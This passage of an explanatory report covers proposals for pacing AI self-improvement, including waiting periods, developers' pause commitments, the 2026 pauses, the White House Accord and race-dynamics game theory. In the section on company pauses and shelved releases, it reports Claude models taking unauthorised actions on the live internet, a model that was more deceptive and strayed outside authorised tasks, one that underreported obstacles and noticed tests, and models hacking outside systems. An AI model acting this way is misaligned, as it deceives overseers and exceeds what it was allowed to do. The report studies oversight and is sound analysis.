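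The law also has to specify when the waiting period starts, because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the period started with an early checkpoint, a company could keep training while it waited and then immediately use a much stronger version. In annawang's design, a developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of an exact checkpoint, and the wait applies to that checkpoint. Under SB 27, the period starts when the developer last changed the model's parameters. This prevents the same evasion, but a developer who retrains a model to fix a safety problem has to wait again.

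### How many generations fit into a year?

If each generation must wait before it can help build the next, the wait limits how many generations can follow one another in a year. A wait of 14 days would allow at most about 26 generations (365 ÷ 14), a wait of 60 days about 6, and a wait of 90 days about 4. These figures assume that a model builds its successor instantly, so the real numbers would be lower.

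| Waiting period | Generations a year if building takes no time | If it takes 10 days | If it takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 36 | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 26 | 15 | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

The 14-day wait makes little difference when a generation takes three months to build, but it removes more than half the generations when building takes ten days. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits the table reasonably well, since the wait has the most effect in the runaway he fears.

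The ceiling limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves. A company that could release only four a year would have good reason to make each a larger step. That might be worse for safety, because people would have fewer chances to find a fault in a slightly weaker model first.

### What weakens the limit

The ceiling also assumes that each model has to help build the next one, but older models can keep working. Suppose a company under a 60-day rule finishes a new model every 30 days. The first model becomes available for research just as the third is finished, so it can help build the fourth. The second can help build the fifth, and so on. The company would finish 12 models a year, twice the supposed maximum, without breaking the rule.

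How much the company loses by using an older model depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a 60-day wait sets the company back only five or six days, because it still does research that would take about 55 days at the faster pace. If the new model would double the pace, the same wait sets the company back 30 days. Staff can also prepare experiments during the wait, and training continues.

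SB 27 would leave two more gaps. First, it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues think a small new model can probably already beat the large older models that a company could still use during a wait of several months. The company could then use the small model for its research and hardly slow down. Second, the bill lets developers serve customers during the wait. A start-up could therefore use a new model for AI research on the day it is released, while the company that built it could not, and the start-up's discoveries might reach that company.

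The exemption for safety work is harder to criticise, because a rule that kept the best model away from safety researchers might defeat its own purpose. But safety work can make models more capable. For example, a safety team might ask a new model to find mistakes in the graders used for reinforcement learning, so that the next model doesn't learn to cheat. Better graders would also help the next model learn to program. The work might qualify as safety research under Anthropic's wording, because the team wasn't trying to make the model more capable.

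SB 27 closes much of this loophole. During the wait, a company may use the model for safety work but may not use what it produces to materially improve frontier training. The safety team could repair the graders but might have to keep them out of the next training run until the wait was over, which would delay some real safety improvements. A company also gains more from a false label when the wait is longer, so an exemption that hardly matters during a 14-day wait could matter a lot during a 90-day one.

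### Is fourteen days worth having?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculated that Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation would gain 84 days in total. He assumed that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations and that research would stop entirely during each wait. He considered even this estimate generous, since there may be fewer than six generations left and research does continue. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

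Allowing for research that continues during the wait, Gould and Bostock estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted that 14 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. The two sets of estimates look consistent, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so any mistake in it would affect both. Lifland also assumed that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement, which is more than Amodei asked for.

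Starting with a short delay could still be useful. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Lifland, who would prefer to pause AI research altogether, also saw value in the practice. A company that tries the rule for two weeks can find out whether its logs show which model did which work, which teams ask for exceptions and how often a safety project turns out to improve capability. A legislature that imposed 90 days without this knowledge might write an exemption so broad that the rule had little effect. Annawang's proposal would start the wait at 10 days, which might rise to 90 because some problems, such as those involving groups of agents, take longer to find.

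This argument depends on the wait getting longer. If it stays at 14 days while AI speeds up research, Anthropic will have tested a rule too weak to matter. Häggström's main objection is moral in any case. He believes that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do. On that view, practising the rule doesn't excuse continuing to build AI. Someone who thinks the danger is real but modest could reasonably accept the 14 days as a first step.

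### Deciding when a restriction ends

A date is the easiest exit condition to apply, because nobody has to judge whether the world has become safer. The 2023 pause letter and the waiting periods both use one. A company also has no reason to rush its tests during a fixed period, since it gains nothing by finishing early. But if Anthropic found a serious fault on the thirteenth day, the waiting period alone would still allow the model to start capability research on the fifteenth. Amodei's outline therefore includes a separate power for the government to block internal use.

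That power requires somebody to decide whether a model is safe enough. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power, but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. His group prefers a limit on the computing that companies may use for AI research, since inspectors can measure computing without settling whether a model is safe. A test would address safety directly, but officials would have to choose the pass mark, and newer models are better at detecting tests.

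Scientific consensus is even harder to establish. The Statement does not say who would qualify as a scientist or who would tally their views. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% presumably gave a lower figure or none, which is a majority but hardly a consensus that developers will proceed safely. Researchers would also have to predict how a machine would behave before anyone had built it.

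Bengio asks for something stricter. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that science must first establish how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Even a kitchen knife does not meet that standard, so if the scientists who decided on consensus adopted it literally, the prohibition would probably be permanent. Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if the conditions are achievable. But the prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions are met, so governments could keep it even after that.

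Public buy-in could mean a vote in a legislature, a referendum or an opinion poll, which might give different results. In a poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't establish that, because some of the 95% may have had no opinion or wanted only light regulation. The two conditions also seem connected, since many of the 64% would presumably consent once the scientists did.

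An American poll could not represent people in other countries, although everyone would bear the risk. Türk wrote that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept, and that people now entering adulthood will inherit decisions in which they had no say. OpenAI similarly said in June, according to Daily Sabah, that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", and it wanted democratic governments to make them. Under the draft treaty, a council of the United States and China would at first decide, which would exclude most of the world's population and include a government that does not answer to voters.

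The exit conditions would also lead to different results if scientists never agreed. The Statement's prohibition would stay in force, so the developers would have to persuade the doubters. Under the waiting period, the new model could start work as soon as the time ran out, unless the agency stepped in.

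## What have developers promised, and what have they done?

None of these rules binds anyone yet, except the 14-day wait that Anthropic set for itself. But AI companies have been promising since 2023 to stop work under conditions they chose themselves. In 2026 two of them did stop some work, though little of it because of those promises.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels as the company's models became more dangerous. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's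 RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment also covered deployment. The policy was close to a promise of a unilateral pause, but from October 2024 until the 2026 rewrite, a footnote said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about such models. For the most dangerous models, it had therefore promised to stop unless it met a standard it had not yet written.

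The promise did affect what Anthropic built at ASL-3. In May 2025 the company activated safeguards that include classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and Claude's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but it introduced them anyway and later judged the burden reasonable. It apparently never had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

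In the same month, Anthropic also made the standard slightly easier to meet. ASL-3 security had never required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control, which Anthropic (2026) calls a minor revision. A 2024 review had found that the company ran one round of tests three days late, and the next version of the policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Both changes have sensible explanations, but a company that writes its own standard can always comply by rewriting it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a sensible revision was also made to ease compliance.

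### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the company's earlier promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to promote the industry measures but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

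In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. American politics had also shifted from regulation towards competitiveness. And a company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for higher levels alone. RAND, a research institute, calls its strictest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, "currently not possible".

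Competition was the other reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member defended the new flexibility as better than locking the company into fixed commitments.

The ambiguity of the tests is a weak reason for dropping the promise, because Anthropic had already dealt with it at ASL-3 by introducing the safeguards when in doubt. The impossibility of building the safeguards is an odder reason, because a promise to pause if safeguards lag matters most when the company can't build them. Anthropic withdrew the promise when it saw that it might soon be unable to. In its defence, it could have kept the promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It considered this, decided that it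 would defeat the purpose of the policy, and told the public what it was giving up.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. In a second post, Mowshowitz wrote that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions. This complaint holds even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would do no good. For example, someone who joined the company in 2024 because it had promised to pause can't undo their work there by resigning.

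### What remains of the promise

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too.

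These conditions do not require Anthropic to delay in the case that people worry about most, when a careless competitor is close behind. This may well be the usual case, since Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's duty as leader also ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it stopped when it was four months ahead, the promise would probably hold it back for at most four months, however dangerous the model was.

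Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has done enough. If their case for going ahead rests heavily on the risk that rivals' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, must also approve the decision. The board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust.

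Later versions partly returned to the original. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even when it had no duty to. This is a statement of intent, and nobody could prove that Anthropic had breached it. As of December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current, so the 14-day wait announced two days earlier was not yet part of the policy. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time.

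Instead of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. One goal was to develop an automated method that finds flaws in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as hundreds of outside testers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Because the company chooses goals it expects to achieve, meeting them shows that it is working on safety but doesn't establish whether that work is keeping up with the danger.

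### OpenAI's promise about self-improvement

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to halt further development if a model reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds for self-improvement. The halt would last until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. An internal safety group advises on such decisions, the chief executive or a delegate makes them, and a committee of the board can reverse them.

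The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. This is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which does not require Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close. But staying more protective than the rival may be a low standard if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

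OpenAI has not announced that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement, so nobody has seen how it would apply its promise to halt. It came closer to such an announcement in cybersecurity, where its framework requires the same halt. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, some experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). On August 7, the company determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have Critical cyber capabilities.

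OpenAI did not stop development completely. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra. A significant number of projects remained paused until they met those rules, while others continued. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the new rules count as the safeguards that the framework required. If they do, OpenAI wrote the standard and judged its own compliance within a few weeks. That may have been the only practical way to respond to a new danger, but it gave outsiders no fixed standard to hold the company to.

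### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model approached a dangerous level of capability before safeguards were ready, it would either put deployment or development on hold or take other measures, such as more precise testing. The February 2025 version, which set the self-improvement thresholds described earlier, warned that the company might follow its own protocols only if others in the field adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Amodei, has suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

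Meta used stronger language in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which said the company would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if Meta could not reduce the risk. That version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not self-improvement. The word "uniquely" has much the same effect as OpenAI's clause about rivals, because a model would not cross the threshold if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible.

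In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical limits for releasing models in its *Risk Management Framework*. One was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A numerical limit is easier to check than a judgement, but this one still permits a lot of lying. It also covers only release, so it would not restrict how xAI used a model in its own research.

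Most of these companies made their promises depend on what their rivals did. If each relaxes when a competitor is careless, one careless company can weaken the promises of all the others. Amodei believes that good practices spread in the same way. Anthropic tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months of its 2023 policy. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, by staying at the front, also induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence. If other companies copied Anthropic's promise to pause, they may also copy its later decision to drop that promise.

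### What the companies stopped in 2026

In August OpenAI paused part of its development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, a narrower pause than Altman's remark about halting training suggests. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while the company used smaller runs to test whether the safeguards worked.

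Anthropic disclosed its own pause two weeks later. In July it had reported that Claude models reached outside systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) describes a more limited pause, which covered the riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) and some cybersecurity tests. Most of the training had resumed by September.

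| Act of restraint | What stopped | What continued | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Smaller runs, and research that met the new security rules | "Great cost and delays" to research; extra computing for monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments, for several weeks; some cybersecurity tests | Other training | Months of work by reassigned engineers; new product features postponed |
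| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra | A new flagship two to six weeks later than planned |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Other research; sale of existing models | More than 100 technical staff moved to other work |

Some of these measures take substantial computing power or staff time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the monitoring system raises a serious alarm and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work in April, before the incidents became public, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

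The summer pauses followed public embarrassments, so it is hard to know what the companies would have done otherwise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Rivals can't plan around a pause they learn about afterwards, and outsiders can't tell whether the company stopped everything it should have.

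### Holding back a release

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) repeats the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that safety test results can lead a company to shelve a planned commercial release.

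In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests it was worse at telling users about obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so its good scores are slightly weaker evidence than the same scores from an older model would be.

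Holding back a release protects customers and anyone they might harm with the model. It does much less to limit self-improvement, which happens inside the company. A developer can shelve a product and still let the model write training code, design experiments or generate practice tasks for its successor. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra in this way, but shelving the model would not have prevented it. Under a waiting period, by contrast, the company can sell a new model immediately but must wait before using it to build the next one.

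Withholding a model could increase the danger from self-improvement. If a company keeps its best model internal, outside researchers can't look for the model's faults, and rivals can't see how far ahead the company is. But the company would also lose revenue, which might eventually slow its research.

### Delaying the next model

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay pretraining, which restricts development directly. Amodei moved the start of training for the next generation from November to January because he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. He said that no incident prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to Reuters. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical employees moved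 from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment, so the company is probably giving up more than the six weeks alone.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. At the rate METR reported in November, the best models' time horizons would grow by about 30% in that time. But the delay applies to pretraining and not to all research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out, so Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning in August without announcing a stop to pretraining.

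Some people doubted that the delay was real. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on LessWrong, and a reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be about to use the same computing for later stages. Another replied that if the announcement were cover for racing ahead, somebody inside Anthropic would probably expose it. The suspicion is reasonable, because only the company knows its original schedule. But moving staff is harder to fake than moving a date, since the people who moved would know if their new jobs were a pretence.

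Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will immediately punish any delay. But other news may have moved the price, and one day's trading can't show that restraint is good for business. Shareholders might also react differently to a delay of a year, or to one that let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers.

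Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, though customers could still use existing ones.

### The White House Accord

All these decisions belonged to single companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump brought six together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred term for AI. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four layers of control:

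1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

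The layers apply during training as well as after release, so they cover models that the public never sees. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, a team whose warnings were ignored by executives could also raise them through the board committee.

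But the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that ignored it would face no legal consequences. Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the Accord mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

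None of the four layers limits self-improvement. They don't set a capability threshold, a waiting period or a maximum share of research that AI may do. An auditor might notice that AI had taken over most of a company's research, and the board committee might then object, but neither would have a rule to cite. A company could comply with all four layers while its models designed their own successors, as long as its controls worked as intended.

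## Should one developer stop if the others do not?

Four of the six companies that signed the Accord had called for a slowdown seventeen days earlier. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his plan for pacing. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk agreed, saying "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026). Google also endorsed the idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four laboratories came out in favour of a slower pace within nine hours.

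No developer offered to slow down first. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was admitting evaluators. He wanted companies to coordinate a slowdown so that they would have time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic had warned in June that a slowdown by one developer could backfire if less cautious ones kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Developers also had financial reasons not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI shares fell in the days after the statements.

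A company that stops alone may lose money, which could tempt it to continue even if stopping were right. Stopping may also let a less careful developer take the lead, and that is a reason to think it would be wrong to stop.

### Two games

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each either pauses or races. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a company by its own standards, counting both profit and safety. Company A's number comes first in each pair.

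| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore race and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused.

Racing alone is worth 4 to a company only if it gets to enjoy its victory. But if people lose control of an AI that the company built in a hurry, its staff and shareholders will suffer along with everyone else. Suppose this risk lowers the value of racing alone to 2.

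| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should now pause if B pauses and race if B races. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, it expects a payoff of 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Pausing is better when p is more than one half.

In the second game, both companies will want to stop, without being threatened, if an inspector's report convinces each that the other has probably stopped. In the first game, the same report would not be enough, because a company that is certain its rival has stopped still gains a point by racing. The payoffs would have to change. A two-point penalty for breaking an agreement, for example, would turn the first game into the second.

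Promises alone may fail even in the second game, as the game theorist Robert Aumann argued about similar games in 1990. A company that intends to race would like its rival to pause, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. So it has a reason to promise a pause whether or not it means to keep the promise.

Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies seem to see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance doesn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. If the companies mean what they say, their position is closer to a game in which each would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. However, a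 company in a true prisoner's dilemma might also ask for assurance, since asking doesn't commit it to anything.

Which game a company is playing depends partly on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose a safe victory is worth 4 and a catastrophe is worth −4. If the probability of catastrophe is q, racing alone is worth 4 − 8q, which falls below 3 once q exceeds 12.5% and reaches 2 at 25%. A company that puts the risk at 5% would value racing alone at 3.6 and race whatever its rival did. A rival that puts the risk at 25% would like to pause, but would race because it would expect the first company to. Two companies with the same values can therefore fail to pause because they disagree about the risk.

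The value of 0 for pausing alone is also questionable, because a company that stops would still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival. Whether pausing alone is worse than joining the race depends on whether a second racer makes the catastrophe more likely, by adding pressure, or less likely, by being more careful and winning. Most of the dispute about stopping alone is over the value of pausing alone.

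### A model of racing with shortcuts

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the effect of pressure on n teams, each trying to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. The larger μ is, the more capability matters for winning compared with reducing safety.

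A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and with e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can raise s until these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e. Above that level, the runner-up would take more risk and overtake it.

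These formulas give the following average risks of disaster when μ = 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No information, e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| No information, e = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Full information, e = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Full information, e = 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the average risk is also higher when teams know how close their rivals are. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut back on safety, and this outweighs the extra care that a leader with a long lead can take.

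This need not count against inspections, because the information in the model is about capability, and an inspector could confirm that a company has stopped a training run without telling its rivals how good its models are. The result for enmity suggests another approach. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A company that sincerely kept this promise would have near-zero enmity towards that project.

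In the model, a team that drops out usually makes everyone safer. With no information and full enmity, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 80% to 75%. This appears to favour stopping alone, but the teams in the model all want the same things and differ only in skill. The model therefore cannot represent the situation Anthropic says it fears, in which a careful company leaves the race to careless ones.

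The model also assumes a single race that ends when one team wins, and it doesn't let a team pause and rejoin. Real developers release a new AI model every few months, can see what their rivals do and respond, and can cause harm long before anyone wins. The model is good evidence about the direction in which competition pushes developers, but its percentages can't be used to estimate the actual risk in 2026.

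### "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"

The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for a view he argues against. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him describing it as the view that the only ethical course is to stop and warn people, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". According to Alexander, its supporters believe that companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, and that their employees should resign, including those who work on safety. He says they also believe that a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries, such as China, to continue.

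Alexander prefers a pause to racing. In a later reply, he wrote that his first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees on, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to "work out a pause among themselves". If bargaining fails, he does not want the careful companies to give up. His fallback, which he calls Plan C, is for them to use whatever lead they have to make their AI safe and release it "at the last possible moment" before careless rivals would beat them.

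Alexander's critics describe Plan C differently. Mowshowitz takes it to cover everything except working for a global pause. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes it as careful companies accelerating as fast as they can and agreeing to pause among themselves only at the critical moment. In his reply, Alexander does not say the companies should wait that long.

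Mowshowitz summarizes Alexander as thinking that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so many of the futures that turn out well will depend on Plan C. If the careful companies stop, they give up Plan C to improve the odds of a plan that will probably fail. An example with invented figures shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a careful company will win if it continues, and that its AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 30% for a careless rival's. If the careful company stops, the risk rises to 30% unless its example persuades the rival to stop too, which would remove the risk. Stopping is then safer only if the chance of persuading the rival is more than two in three. If the careful company's AI carried a 25% risk instead, that chance would only need to be more than one in six.

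Alexander's argument therefore depends on careful companies being much safer than careless ones. Mowshowitz respects the view that building superintelligence in a race is nearly hopeless, however careful the winner is, but is not fully convinced by it. The argument also depends on the careful company winning. If that company would win only half the time, continuing would carry a 20% risk, and a one-in-three chance of persuading the rival to stop too would justify stopping.

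Decker (2026) supports Alexander on economic grounds in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the start-up Mechanize. Decker argues that companies can afford extra monitoring and delays only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. This is essentially the full-information result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

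Decker also thinks AI will have no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, so a pause now would use up the lead too early. But to keep a three-month lead for three years, a company has to keep building better models, which also brings the dangerous ones closer. Decker's timing argument would be more persuasive if the lead were likely to grow.

Mowshowitz makes the simpler moral argument that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He agrees that an extreme version of SURA could damage Plan C, but tentatively expects moderate versions to help with both plans. For example, a few prominent resignations could persuade politicians to act without any company losing its lead. He also says that continuing seems wrong whatever the consequences, although he doesn't usually reason that way. Someone who accepts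 this will not be persuaded by a calculation involving 10% and 30%, just as most people would not let a relatively careful poisoner poison the water supply to stop a careless one from doing so.

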